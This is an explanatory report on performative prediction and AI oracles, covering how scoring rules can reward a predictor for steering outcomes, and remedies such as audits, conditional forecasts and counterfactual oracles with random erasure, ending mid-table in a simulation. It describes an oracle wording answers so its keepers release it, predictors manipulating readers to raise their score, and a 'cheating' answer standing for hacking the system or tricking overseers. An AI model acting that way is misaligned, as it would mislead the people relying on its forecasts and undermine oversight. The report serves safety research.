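# Zero-sum competition among predictors as an alternative to erasing their answers

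## Predictions that change their own outcomes

A performative prediction is a prediction that influences the outcome it is about. For example, consumers who read a forecast of rising prices change what they buy, which in turn changes inflation. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, adds predictions of crime, which change where the police deploy, and predictions of mortality, which change how much healthcare people use. According to *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022), the estimates on the property website Zillow directly affect what houses sell for.

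Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, quantify the effect in a toy economy of 26 fictional companies. A company's actual profit is 70% of what it would have earned without any forecast, plus 60% of the forecast. If a company would have earned 6 without a forecast, a forecast of 6 is accurate as long as it stays unpublished, but once investors and customers see it, the company earns 7.8. Publishing 7.8 instead raises the profit to 8.88, and only a forecast of 10.5 remains accurate after publication.

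Economists argued about this long before anyone applied it to AI. Oskar Morgenstern, who later helped to found game theory, held in his 1928 thesis that accurate economic forecasting was impossible, because any forecast with enough authority would lead people to act in ways that changed the result. He thought this difficulty applied to social events but not natural ones. Investors respond to warnings, whereas an iceberg, as Levmore (2026) remarks in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, does not respond to a captain's. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) gave the phenomenon its present name in *Performative Prediction* and brought it into machine learning, where the standard theory had assumed that predictions cannot affect the source of the data. Zezulka and Genin (2025), in *Prediction, Performativity, and Potential Outcomes*, trace the word "performative" to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who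 used it for utterances that establish a state of affairs as well as describing one, in lectures published posthumously in 1962.

### Oracles

An oracle is an AI system restricted to answering questions. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined the idea as a safety measure in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They worried that a system far more capable than people would have great power to direct the future according to whatever flawed goals it had, and that nobody had found a general solution. Restricting the system to answers narrows the problem, because it can then affect the world only through what it tells a person, the decision maker, who chooses what to do.

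Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the oracle is in a box with no leaks, but point out that its answers still reach the world through the people who read them. In the worst case they consider, a very skilled oracle words its answers so that its keepers let it out.

The problem here can arise even if the oracle never escapes or persuades anyone. A decision maker asks for next year's inflation, the oracle gives a number, people act on it, and their actions change inflation. If training rewards the oracle for accuracy, some numbers will earn it more reward than others because of how people react to them. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues raise this worry in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), which proposes a purely predictive system called Scientist AI. They note that an AI that maximised the long-term accuracy of its predictions might do well by making the world more predictable.

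A human forecaster who is paid a bonus for accuracy is in the same position, and much of the theory comes from work on human experts. In this report, a "predictor" is any person or AI system that states probabilities for outcomes and receives a score for them.

### Scoring a probability report

A predictor is asked a question with a fixed list of possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. The predictor's report *p* assigns a probability to each outcome, and the probabilities add up to 1. After outcome *i* occurs, a scoring rule gives the report a numerical score *S*(*p*, *i*), which might determine a human predictor's payment or serve as an AI system's reward in training. If the outcomes occur with probabilities *q*, the expected score *S*(*p*, *q*) is the average of the possible scores, weighted by *q*.

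The quadratic score is a common choice:

*S*(*p*, *i*) = 2*p*ᵢ − (*p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²)

Suppose a predictor believes that the chance of rain tomorrow is 70%. Four possible reports would pay as follows.

| Reported chance of rain | Score if it rains | Score if it stays dry | Expected score at a true 70% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
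| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

The honest report has the highest expected score. With two outcomes, a misreport lowers the expected score by 2(*p* − *q*)², where *p* is now the reported chance of rain and *q* the believed chance, so overstating the chance by 20 points lowers the expected score as much as understating it by 20.

A scoring rule is strictly proper when this holds for every possible belief, that is, when the expected score is highest only if the predictor reports what it truly believes. The logarithmic score, log *p*ᵢ, is strictly proper too. With its sign reversed it is the loss that developers minimise when they train large language models to predict text, as Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) note in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*. (To speak of an AI system's beliefs at all is an assumption, and they make it openly.)

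The example used rain because no report changes the weather. Strict properness guarantees honesty only when the report can't affect the outcome. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, found this condition stated in a 1956 paper by McCarthy, who assumed that neither the forecaster nor the person paying for the forecast could influence the event. Most later work on scoring rules assumes the same, usually without comment.

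### From the report to the outcome

When people react to a report, *q* depends on that report. Oesterheld and colleagues write *f*(*p*) for the probabilities of the outcomes given that the predictor has reported *p*. The expected score becomes *S*(*p*, *f*(*p*)), so the report also affects the probabilities it is scored against. They assume that the predictor knows *f* and the person asking does not, which suits a very capable oracle.

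A fixed point is a report for which *f*(*p*) = *p*, in other words a prediction that is still accurate after people have reacted to it. The forecast of 10.5 played that part in the toy economy. There may be more than one. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI system predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, with readers deciding on the strength of the prediction whether to withdraw their money. Writing *p* for the reported probability of a run, they set the resulting probability at

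*f*(*p*) = *p* − 1.5 (*p* − 0.1)(*p* − 0.6)(*p* − 0.9)

If the newspaper prints 10%, 60% or 90%, the actual risk matches the report. Other reports don't match. For example, if it prints 30%, the risk is about 25%, and if it prints 75%, the risk is about 77%. The fixed point at 60% is unstable, because a report slightly above or below it produces a risk even further from 60% in the same direction. The sociologist Robert Merton also used an imaginary bank run when he coined the phrase "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948.

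In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, answered Morgenstern by proving that a fixed point exists whenever *f* is continuous, meaning that a small change in the report never makes the outcome jump. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) explain the argument with a drawing in their survey *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*. The drawing is a square with the reported probability on the horizontal axis and the resulting probability on the vertical axis, so the two are equal along the diagonal. The curve of *f* starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge, so a curve without breaks must meet the diagonal somewhere.

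The guarantee fails when there is a break. Boeken and colleagues give a stylised example from the Covid-19 pandemic. Policy makers impose social distancing whenever the forecast probability of a large wave of infections exceeds one half, and distancing always works. Any forecast above one half then prevents the wave and any other forecast lets it happen, so no published forecast can be correct.

Boeken and colleagues call a forecast self-fulfilling if it causes itself to be correct and self-defeating if it causes itself to be incorrect. In practice people use the words more loosely, to describe whether a prediction makes the predicted outcome more or less likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner give everyday examples. When a video site predicts that a visitor will like a clip, it displays the clip prominently, which makes the visitor more likely to watch it. When a traffic service reports that a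 road is quiet, drivers go there and fill it up.

Self-fulfilling and self-defeating predictions are not good or bad in themselves. Doctors estimate a patient's risk of dying in order to lower it, and Zezulka and Genin observe that we usually want predictions of high risk to defeat themselves. They worry more about an employment office that scores people for their risk of long-term unemployment and then withholds its best training courses from those with the highest scores. Those people stay out of work, partly because they lack training, and the records make the scores look accurate, whereas a self-defeating prediction would at least show up as an error.

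### Influence and manipulation

Some influence is desirable, because people ask for predictions so that they can act on them. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, calls this influence "a feature, not a bug". Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, takes the same view of oracles and sees the danger in the choice between answers. His example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed, knowing that her investors will also read the answer. If either 10% or 90% would be accurate once announced, an oracle that picks one is making a decision about her company, and her question gives no basis for that decision.

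A predictor can influence an outcome without manipulating it. For scoring purposes, it manipulates when it gives a report because of the report's effect on the outcome, and that effect raises its score. If it reports what it expects to happen once people have read the report, and readers then act on it, the influence is honest. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) similarly distinguishes honestly forecasting the consequences of one's own answers from making predictions in order to influence outcomes.

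Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's distinction between learning and steering makes this more exact. Let *p*₀ be the report people are reacting to now, and *p* a new report that might replace it. In terms of scores, their decomposition reads

*S*(*p*, *f*(*p*)) = *S*(*p*, *f*(*p*₀)) + [*S*(*p*, *f*(*p*)) − *S*(*p*, *f*(*p*₀))]

The first term on the right is the score that the new report would earn if the world stayed as it is. A predictor raises this term by learning, which is the desired behavior. The bracketed term is the change in score that comes from changing the world, and raising it is called steering. The equation is true by construction, but it separates learning from steering, which the total score combines. A predictor rewarded only on the total gains as much from a point earned by steering as from a point earned by learning. Manipulation means choosing reports in order to raise the bracketed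 term.

A predictor can learn to steer outcomes with its predictions without having anything like an intention to do so. A training process that tries many versions of a system and keeps whichever scores best will favour steering if steering improves the score.

A predictor can manipulate its readers with an accurate report. Suppose two newspapers, each with its own AI system, both print a 90% chance of a run on the bank. One system started from an earlier estimate and revised it as readers reacted, until the estimate stopped changing. The other compared the expected scores of all possible reports and chose the one with the highest. Both predictions are accurate, so an auditor who checked them against events could not tell them apart, yet only the second system manipulated its readers. A manipulative predictor may also choose a report that is not a fixed point, in which case the report is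 inaccurate as well.

This steering is a safety problem because strictly proper scoring rules generally give higher scores when the outcome is easier to predict, as the next section derives, and a predictable outcome is not necessarily a good one. Hudson worries about a gradual push towards predictability in inflation, crime and health, with side effects that nobody chose. As an extreme case, he notes that a dead person is much more predictable than a living one.

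### Three remedies

Armstrong and O'Rourke reward an oracle only in a few randomly chosen episodes in which nobody reads its answer. An episode is one question with its answer and, if the answer is scored, the outcome. Oesterheld and colleagues discuss training methods that ignore a prediction's influence on the outcome by holding the outcome probabilities fixed while adjusting the report. Hudson tries to make that influence useless to the predictor through competition. Each predictor receives its own score minus the average score of its rivals on the same outcome, so steering towards an outcome that is easier to predict should help the rivals as much as the predictor that did it.

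## Why proper scoring rules reward self-fulfilling predictions

A strictly proper scoring rule gives an honest report the highest expected score when the probabilities are fixed. A predictor that can change the probabilities can also compare the expected scores that honest reports would get under different probabilities, and no strictly proper rule makes those scores all equal.

### What an honest report earns

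Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery showed in 2007 that the strictly proper scoring rules are the ones whose expected score has the form

*S*(*p*, *q*) = *G*(*p*) + *g*(*p*) · (*q* − *p*)

Here *p* is the report, *q* is the true probability of each outcome, and *G* is a strictly convex function, meaning its graph curves upwards everywhere, like a bowl. *g*(*p*) is the slope of *G* at *p*. With several outcomes, it has one component for each, and the dot means multiplying matching components and adding the results. Any strictly convex *G* produces a strictly proper score, so we can choose a score by choosing *G*.

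For a yes-or-no event, the formula can be shown on a graph of *G* over the probabilities from 0 to 1. The expected score is the height, at the true probability *q*, of the line tangent to the curve at the reported probability. Because the curve bends upward, it lies above each tangent line except at the point where they touch. The expected score therefore can't exceed *G*(*q*), and it equals *G*(*q*) only when the reported probability is *q*, meaning the report is honest.

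An honest report therefore earns *G*(*q*), which varies with *q*. For the quadratic score and a yes-or-no event, *G*(*q*) = 2*q*² − 2*q* + 1. An honest report earns 0.50 if the event has a 50% chance, 0.68 at 80%, 0.82 at 90% and 1 at 100%. The curve is symmetric around 50%, so honest reports of 10% and 90% earn the same.

A reader commenting on an early online version of this work asked whether some other score could give every honest report the same expected score. That would require a flat *G*, which would leave the predictor with no reason to prefer an honest report to a false one, because misreporting lowers the expected score only if *G* curves upward.

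Boeken and colleagues split the expected quadratic loss into two parts. In the scale used here, the split reads

*S*(*p*, *q*) = 1 − 2*q*(1 − *q*) − 2(*p* − *q*)²

The last term is the penalty for a misreport. The middle term measures how unpredictable the event is, and it is largest at 50%. If the predictor has no influence on *q*, it can't change the middle term, and getting an easy question is luck. Once *q* depends on the report, the predictor can raise its score by shrinking either term, including by steering the event toward a more predictable outcome, which shrinks the middle one.

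### The best report in a simple case

Suppose that readers' reactions nudge the probability of an event towards whatever the predictor reports:

*f*(*p*) = 0.8 + 0.2(*p* − 0.8)

Each 10-point increase in the report raises the actual probability by 2 points, and the only fixed point is 80%. With the quadratic score, which for two outcomes is *S* = 4*pq* − 2*q* − 2*p*² + 1, where *p* is the report and *q* is the actual probability, five possible reports would earn the following scores.

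| Report | Resulting probability | Score of an honest report at that probability | Penalty for error | Expected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 80% | 0.680 | 0 | 0.680 |
| 85% | 81% | 0.692 | 0.003 | 0.689 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.705 | 0.013 | 0.692 |
| 95% | 83% | 0.718 | 0.029 | 0.689 |
| 100% | 84% | 0.731 | 0.051 | 0.680 |

The report with the highest expected score is 90%, even though the predictor's own estimate of the event's probability after that report is 82%. That probability is slightly higher than it would have been after an honest report. A report of 100% would be 16 points too high, yet it would have exactly the same expected score as an honest report.

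An honest report scores lower than a slightly exaggerated one because the penalty for small errors is tiny. If the predictor moves from 80% to 81%, the event's probability rises to 80.2%. The event becomes more predictable, which adds 0.0024 to the expected score, while the error of 0.8 percentage points subtracts about 0.0001. The penalty grows with the square of the error and the gain grows roughly in proportion to the exaggeration, so some exaggeration always raises the score. The predictor stops where exaggerating further would add as much to the penalty as to the gain.

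Treutlein, Hudson and Oesterheld (2022), in *Proper scoring rules don't guarantee predicting fixed points*, derive the stopping point by setting the derivative of *S*(*p*, *f*(*p*)) to zero. After rearranging, the best report satisfies

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) × *g*(*p*) / *g*′(*p*)

unless it is exactly 0% or 100%. The left side is the error in the report. On the right, *f*′ is the strength of the predictor's influence, *g* is the reward for pushing the probability up, and *g*′ measures how harshly the score punishes errors near *p*. In the example, 0.2 × 1.6 / 4 gives the error of 0.08.

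Scoring a predictor is equivalent to offering it a series of securities that each pay $1 if the event happens, each at a slightly higher price than the last. A predictor with no influence over the event buys every security priced below its estimate of the probability and then stops. But if buying a few more at a loss would make the event likelier, the loss may be worth taking because the securities it already owns would become more valuable. Similarly, a crypto trader might buy their own NFTs at high prices to generate hype.

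Whether the predictor overstates or understates the probability depends on how people react to the prediction. If they reacted against it, with a slope of −0.2 instead of 0.2, the best report would be about 76% and the actual probability about 81%, so the predictor would understate the probability in order to raise it. With a slope of 0.3, the best report is 100%, although the event then happens 86% of the time.

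The logarithmic score roughly halves the error in this case. Its best report is about 85.5%, which results in a probability of 81.1%. It also never leads a predictor to claim certainty about an uncertain event, because the penalty would be infinite if the claim were wrong. Treutlein and colleagues count this as a safety advantage over the quadratic score, whose best reports are often 0% or 100%.

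### Choosing among fixed points

The imaginary bank run has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Under the quadratic score, these reports receive 0.82, 0.52 and 0.82. Predicting that the bank is probably safe therefore scores the same as predicting that it will probably fail, and both score well above the uncertain prediction of 60%.

Treutlein and colleagues prove that every strictly proper score creates a preference of this kind. For any fixed point, either all the higher fixed points have better expected scores or all the lower ones do (or both). If the predictor keeps its report unchanged, its expected score is a straight-line function of the true probability, so moving that probability in at least one direction doesn't lower the score. Updating the report to match the new probability then raises the score, because the scoring rule is strictly proper. Oesterheld and colleagues extend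 this to any number of outcomes by showing that a fixed point that is a weighted average of other fixed points is never the best one. In the bank's case, 60% would therefore not be the best fixed point under any strictly proper score.

The designer's choice of score can decide which extreme the predictor prefers. Treutlein and colleagues give the examples *G*(*p*) = *p*² and *G*(*p*) = (1 − *p*)². With the first, honest reports of 10%, 60% and 90% score 0.01, 0.36 and 0.81, so the predictor prefers the run. The second reverses this preference. Both scores are strictly proper, and a predictor with no influence would report honestly under either. Apart from a constant, the first is half the quadratic score plus a bonus added whenever the bank run happens. Such a bonus can't distort the report of a predictor that can't cause the event, so a score that includes one still passes the usual test.

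The comparison so far covers only accurate reports. If the predictor can report any probability, its best choice under the quadratic score is to say that a run is certain. The actual risk then becomes 94.6% and the expected score 0.892. Among reports that keep the risk low, the best is about 3%, which leads to a risk of about 8% and a score of 0.844. Predicting a certain run scores higher here only because of the particular curve that Oesterheld and colleagues chose for the readers' reactions, and a slightly different curve could make the low report score higher. Either way, the depositors' losses don't affect the scores.

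### How often the best report is wrong, and by how much

The problem in the 80% example is general. Oesterheld and colleagues first prove that for any strictly proper score, and any fixed point that gives every outcome some chance, there is a pattern of reactions *f* whose only fixed point is this one, but under which a different report scores higher. Under the reactions in their proof, a change in the report always moves the outcome probabilities by less than the change itself.

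The proof starts from an extreme case in which every prediction comes true, so the predictor picks the report with the highest *G*. If the reactions are then weakened very slightly, pulling all results a little towards the chosen fixed point, that point becomes the only fixed point. But scores change smoothly, so the report that was clearly better before is still better.

Their second theorem shows how common this is. The theorem assumes that the score is smooth and that *f* is drawn at random from a broad family of smooth functions, with its values and slopes spread out rather than concentrated on particular numbers. With probability 1, no report strictly between the extremes is then both a fixed point and the best report. The formula for the error explains why. If the best report is accurate, the left side is zero, so the right side must be zero too. That would take a coincidence, with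 either the readers' reactions flat at exactly that point or the point exactly at the bottom of *G*, which is 50% for the quadratic score.

"Almost never" depends on the random draw. If a predictor has no influence, *f* is flat and the ordinary guarantee of honesty holds. This case is common in practice, but the theorem assigns it probability zero. The theorem applies to questions where influence exists, and it doesn't show how large the errors are.

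The error of the best report has an upper bound that depends on how strongly the outcome reacts to the report. Let *f* give the outcome's probability for each report, and let *L* be its steepest slope, the largest number of points by which that probability can move for each point of change in the report. For a yes-or-no event, the error is at most *L*/2 under the quadratic score and about 0.22*L* under the logarithmic score. A slope of 0.25 therefore allows errors of up to 12.5 and 5.5 points, respectively. If *L* is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the report's distance from it is at most the same bound divided by 1 − *L*. In calculations for straight-line reactions with slopes between 0 and 1, the largest errors reached these bounds for slopes up to 0.5. They shrank for steeper slopes, because every report comes closer to being true as the slope approaches 1.

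A predictor can have a small error and still strongly influence the outcome. In one of their constructions, the only fixed point is 80% and the slope below it is 0.97. If the predictor reports 0%, the actual probability is 2.4%. The prediction would look very good to an observer, and its quadratic score is 0.952, against 0.680 for the honest 80%. Yet reporting 0% instead of 80% lowers the event's probability from 80% to 2.4%. For this reason, they prove no useful bound on the distance to the fixed point when the slope can come arbitrarily close to 1.

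They also simulated questions with five possible outcomes under the quadratic score. For each outcome, they randomly drew the probabilities that would result if the predictor declared that outcome certain. For all other reports, they averaged these results, weighted by the reported probabilities. They then searched for the best report. They abandoned 52 of the 1,000 cases because the search took longer than two minutes, which left 948.

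Each error is a distance, the square root of the summed squared differences across the five outcomes. The mean error was 0.100, about what results from overstating one outcome by 7 points and understating another by 7. The median was 0.076, and a quarter of the errors were above 0.138. The mean distance between the best report and the fixed point was larger, at 0.152.

Stronger influence was only weakly correlated with larger errors (0.31). The position of the fixed point mattered somewhat more, and errors tended to be larger when it was far from an even split among the five outcomes. The theoretical bound was much too high here, exceeding the actual error by 0.40 on average.

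These numbers come from invented reactions, and no one has measured *f* for a real oracle. Oesterheld and colleagues call them an initial estimate. Investors and voters probably don't react much like the simulated readers, who respond to a prediction in five random directions. Treutlein and colleagues add that one yes-or-no prediction may have little influence, but that influence could build up over many predictions. Their model covers only a single prediction, so it leaves this out.

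### Looking for a better score

The designer can't control *f*′ in the error formula, but can reduce the error by choosing a *G* for which *g*/*g*′ is small everywhere. With the exponential function *G*(*p*) = *e*^(*Kp*)/*K*, *g*/*g*′ equals 1/*K* at every point, so the error is at most *L*/*K*. The designer can make the error as small as desired by choosing a large enough *K*, provided that the event has only two outcomes and the designer knows a limit on the predictor's influence.

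In the 80% example, *K* = 20 reduces the error to one percentage point: the predictor reports 81.25% and the actual probability is 80.25%. But the same misreport is then penalized nearly nine million times as heavily when the true probability is 90% as when it is 10%. Oesterheld and colleagues remark that nobody could sensibly pay a human millions of dollars for accuracy near one probability and a few cents near another. An AI system trained this way might learn to predict well only in the range where the penalties are large, and Treutlein and colleagues expect numerical problems in training.

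Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a cleverer score could not avoid this. Any proper score that guarantees a small error for yes-or-no events must have stakes that vary enormously. The ratio between the largest and smallest stakes grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks, even among probabilities between, say, 25% and 75%.

The exponential score keeps the error tiny, but it also strengthens the incentive to steer the outcome. Its *G* rises steeply with the predicted probability, so in the bank run an accurate prediction of 90% scores nearly nine million times as high as an accurate prediction of 10%. A mirrored version would favour the safe bank by the same factor. A designer who knew in advance which outcome was good could choose the version that favours it, but would then have built a system that pursues that outcome.

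Oesterheld and colleagues prove that with three or more outcomes, for any given limit on influence, there is some level of accuracy that no strictly proper score can guarantee. With three outcomes the possible reports fill a triangle, and *G* is a bowl-shaped surface over it, with contour lines joining points of equal height. If the predictor shifts its report along a contour, away from the truth, the sideways part of the error barely lowers its expected score, because *G* has almost no slope in that direction. If readers respond to this shift by moving the actual probabilities uphill, the predictor gets the full gain from that move and loses almost nothing for the inaccurate report. With two outcomes there is no sideways direction, which is why the exponential score works there.

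The proof shows only that an error of at least about 0.013 times the slope *L* is unavoidable when *L* is small. This rules out an arbitrarily accurate score, but someone might still find one that is accurate enough for a given purpose. That score would still favor some fixed points over others, a preference that comes from the curvature of *G* and affects all strictly proper scores.

### Fining the predictor for misreports

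*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds an audit to the scoring rule. The event has a true probability *p* before anyone hears the prediction. The predictor knows *p* but can report a different number, and it pays a fine if an audit catches the misreport. The chance of being caught is zero for an honest report and rises with the report's distance from *p*. Chan has in mind something like a financial institution that misstates an economic figure and whose documents a court can subpoena.

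He considers two kinds of influence. Under "drift", the probability moves part of the way towards the report, as in the 80% example. Under "reversion", extreme reports pull the probability back towards 50%, as when voters stay at home because their candidate seems certain to win. He proves that, under both, no strictly proper score that treats the two outcomes alike makes reporting *p* optimal unless *p* is 0%, 50% or 100%. This holds no matter how large the fine is.

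Even a huge fine doesn't eliminate misreporting because, as before, the chance of being caught starts out flat. Very close to *p*, a misreport carries almost no risk, but the gain from influence begins at once. A chance of detection that rose steeply from the first small misreport could outweigh the gain, but Chan's audits don't work like that. Large fines do shrink the misreport. Chan derives the best report exactly for the quadratic score under drift. In the 80% example, if the chance of detection equals the squared misreport, a fine as large as the whole range of the score reduces the report from 90% to about 84%. Reducing it to 81% takes a fine of 5.4 times that range.

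Chan also numerically compared the quadratic and logarithmic scores with the spherical score, another strictly proper rule. Under reversion, the quadratic and spherical scores produced reports closer to *p* than the logarithmic score did. Under drift, no score produced the closest reports for every *p*. A designer who doesn't know how people will react therefore has little basis for choosing among them.

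Chan's solution is to stop scoring accuracy. The predictor receives a fixed payment, like a salary, and is fined according to how far its report is from *p*. Since the payment doesn't depend on the outcome, the predictor gains nothing by influencing it, and it avoids fines by reporting *p*. This works within the model, but someone has to be able to tell how far the report is from *p*. An auditor might find a human institution's real estimate in its files. Chan admits that an inaccurate forecast may look as plausible as a true one, and that he doesn't know how to impose such a fine on an algorithm.

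Chan defines honesty as reporting the probability that held before the report, but that probability isn't always a fixed point, meaning a report that stays accurate once made. Under reversion, reporting 80% for an event with an original chance of 80% lowers the chance to about 69%, whereas a report of about 73% would have been accurate. A predictor that followed Chan's incentives perfectly would then mislead anyone who wanted to know what was going to happen.

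### Predictions for each possible action

Boeken and colleagues instead use conditional predictions, which give a separate set of probabilities for what will happen under each action the decision maker could take. In their Covid-19 example, no single published probability could be correct, but the pair "many infections without social distancing, few with it" can be. The forecast affects infections only by affecting whether policy makers impose distancing, so it makes no further difference once that action is given. They call this property forecast-invariance.

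They prove that if one knows only which variables can affect which, a correct conditional prediction is guaranteed to exist exactly when the chosen conditions block every path by which the forecast could affect the outcome. That is a strong assumption in real cases. For example, a prediction conditional on government policy still influences its own outcome if people read the forecast and choose to stay at home. They concede that forecast-invariance may be hard to justify in practice.

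Ordinary scores fail even when this condition holds. An impossibility theorem applies to any score under which a slightly wrong report about an easily predicted probability can earn more than an honest report about a harder one, and this includes all the usual scores. The theorem covers every way a decision maker might turn predictions into actions, either by a fixed rule or with some randomness that gives every action a chance. For some of these ways, the report that scores best is wrong even about an action the decision maker takes.

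Their example has two actions. An event has a 50% chance under the first action and a 25% chance under the second. The decision maker takes the second action only if the prediction for the first is at most 40% and the prediction for the second is at least 40%. An honest predictor therefore triggers the first action and has an expected score of 0.50 on the quadratic score used above. A predictor that reports 40% for both actions triggers the second and has an expected score of 0.58, even though its report for that action is 15 percentage points too high. Misreporting still has the higher expected score if the decision maker ignores the predictions a third of the time and picks an action at random.

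That decision rule is contrived, since it stops selecting the easy action as soon as the prediction about that action becomes accurate. A decision maker who takes the action with the most attractive prediction would get an accurate report about that action, though the predictor may lie about the others. The theorem shows that a designer who knows nothing about how people will use the predictions can't rely on a score alone.

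Boeken and colleagues offer two solutions, each with an added requirement. The first requires knowledge of the decision maker's goals. Suppose the decision maker always takes the action that looks best according to the predictions, and each result can be given a value between 0 and 1. The predictor receives that value as its main reward, which gives it a reason to bring about the best action. It also receives a small accuracy bonus, which is a strictly proper score between 0 and 1 multiplied by a number Δ. The bonus must be too small for a worse but more predictable action to earn a higher total reward, so the designer has to know that the expected values of any two actions differ by more than Δ. Under these assumptions, the report with the highest expected reward leads to the best action and is accurate about it. But the predictor now has a stake in the outcome, so if the stated values omit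 something people care about, it is rewarded for ignoring that too.

The second way removes the reward for predictability and penalises only the error, which under the quadratic score is (*p* − *q*)². The designer can't observe *q*, only whether the event happened, so Boeken and colleagues estimate the penalty from repeated outcomes. Suppose the same prediction applies to two independent occasions, and let *y*₁ and *y*₂ each be 1 if the event happened on that occasion and 0 if it didn't. For a single action, their estimate then reduces to (*p* − *y*₁)(*p* − *y*₂), whose average is exactly (*p* − *q*)². More occasions make the estimate less noisy, but two are enough to make the incentive correct.

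In the 80% example, the expected penalty is now zero for the honest report and 0.0064 for the report of 90%, so the honest report scores better. This doesn't contradict the impossibility results, which concern scores based on a single outcome. It requires only that some correct prediction exists, not forecast-invariance. For conditional predictions, the estimate needs at least two results for every action.

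A lender that gives the same default risk to thousands of similar borrowers could score its predictor this way, as long as their defaults are independent. But next year's inflation and a run on a particular bank each happen only once, and a published prediction is likely to have the most influence on such events. Even where repetition is possible, the penalty is zero at every fixed point, so the score would give a predictor of bank runs no reason to prefer either 10% or 90% over the other. Some training methods that ignore a prediction's influence also lead to fixed points without ranking them, and they don't need repeated outcomes.

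## Random erasure of the answer

Armstrong and O'Rourke keep an ordinary proper score but change which answers receive it. They begin with an oracle whose operators always switch it off without reward before anyone reads its answer. Such an oracle has no incentive to manipulate its readers, but also none to answer well. They therefore score a few answers that nobody reads and publish all the others unscored.

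### One episode

The user first specifies a quantity *F*, such as a company's profit next year, and a source that will later report its value. The oracle gives an answer *o*. A random draw then decides whether to hide the answer, with a small probability set by the designer. Hiding the answer is called erasure, written *E*.

If the draw spares the answer, the operators shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. The episode is over, and only then does anyone read the answer. If erasure happens, no person ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits until the source reports the value of *F*, and pays the oracle a proper score *S*(*F*, *o*). Armstrong and O'Rourke call this design a counterfactual oracle. Its reward is

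*R* = I_E · *S*(*F*, *o*)

where I_E is 1 if erasure happens and 0 otherwise. The expected reward of an answer is therefore the probability of erasure multiplied by the answer's average score in erased episodes. The answer can't change the first factor, because the draw is random. It can't change *F* in an erased episode either, because nobody has read it. That restores the condition under which proper scores guarantee honesty, and the best answer is the expected value of *F* given erasure, whatever would have happened if people had read it.

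The expected score still has two parts, one for how unpredictable *F* is and one for the oracle's error, but the oracle can now affect only the error. The probability of erasure scales the expected reward of every answer equally, so making erasure rarer doesn't change which answer is best, but it leaves fewer scored episodes to learn from.

With erasure, the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. Such a prediction can be correct even when no published forecast could be accurate. In the Covid-19 example, if policy makers do nothing when they see no forecast, the wave comes in every erased episode, and the counterfactual oracle reports it as certain. When officials read this, they get the warning they need to impose distancing and prevent the wave, although the report is then wrong about what follows.

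One erasure can cover many questions, with the scores added together. The oracle can also name the most likely value of a variable and give its probability *p*, provided that the average score for an accurate report, *G*(*p*), rises with *p*. With *G*(*p*) = *p*², naming an outcome with a 50% chance scores 0.25 on average, and naming one with a 2% chance scores 0.0004. The symmetric quadratic score would fail here because it gives an average of 0.50 for the first and 0.96 for the second, so the oracle would score higher by naming an outcome that almost certainly won't happen.

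People can ask only questions whose outcomes the automatic system can check. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of asking whether a medical treatment will work. The answer is informative only if people test the treatment even in the episodes where they never see the answer.

### What the reader gets

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, as a counterfactual oracle for their 26 fictional companies. In an erased episode, the companies earn their baseline profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. The network received the name of one company at a time and learned only from erased episodes.

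The network's error fell to zero in the episodes where nobody read its answer. In the episodes where people read it, the error levelled off well above zero, because the network kept predicting the profit a company would make if nobody saw the forecast. A published forecast of 6 leads to a profit of 7.8, and every other forecast is also too low by 30% of this baseline profit. The mean squared error across the 26 companies therefore stays at about 19, however long the training lasts.

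The experiment confirms the algebra in a case where the network had only 26 numbers to learn and no way to cheat. Armstrong later ran a simulation that included a way to cheat. A predictor states a number *x* between −5 and 5, an outcome *y* follows, and the loss is (*x* − *y*)². The outcome varies randomly around an average that depends on *x*. The two fixed points are −2 and 4, but the outcome is much noisier at 4. Armstrong also added a cheating answer at 2.5, which represents an output that hacks the system or tricks the people running it, and gave it a loss of zero.

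He compared four designs, running each of the first three 1,000 times for 10,000 rounds. The first did not account for its own influence and stated the average of all outcomes so far. The second could choose only among the 11 whole numbers. It tried them all for 1,000 rounds, then kept to the one with the lowest average loss. This is a version of the low-bandwidth oracle, the other design in Armstrong and O'Rourke's paper. People read every answer from such an oracle, but it must choose from a short list that its designers consider safe. The third design worked like the second but could choose among 101 numbers, in steps of a tenth.

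The fourth was a counterfactual oracle whose answer was erased in one round out of ten. It used the same averaging method as the blind predictor, but only on outcomes from erased rounds, when the system published a zero instead of its answer. The table gives the answer each design settled on and what Armstrong's formulas imply when people act on it.

| Design | Answer | Average outcome | Expected squared error |
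| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Blind to its influence, 69.3% of runs | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Blind to its influence, 30.7% of runs | −5 | −8 | 9 |
| 11 answers, 50.3% of runs | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| 11 answers, 49.7% of runs | −3 | −4 | 1 |
| 101 answers | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Counterfactual, one erasure in ten | 1 | 2 | 2 |

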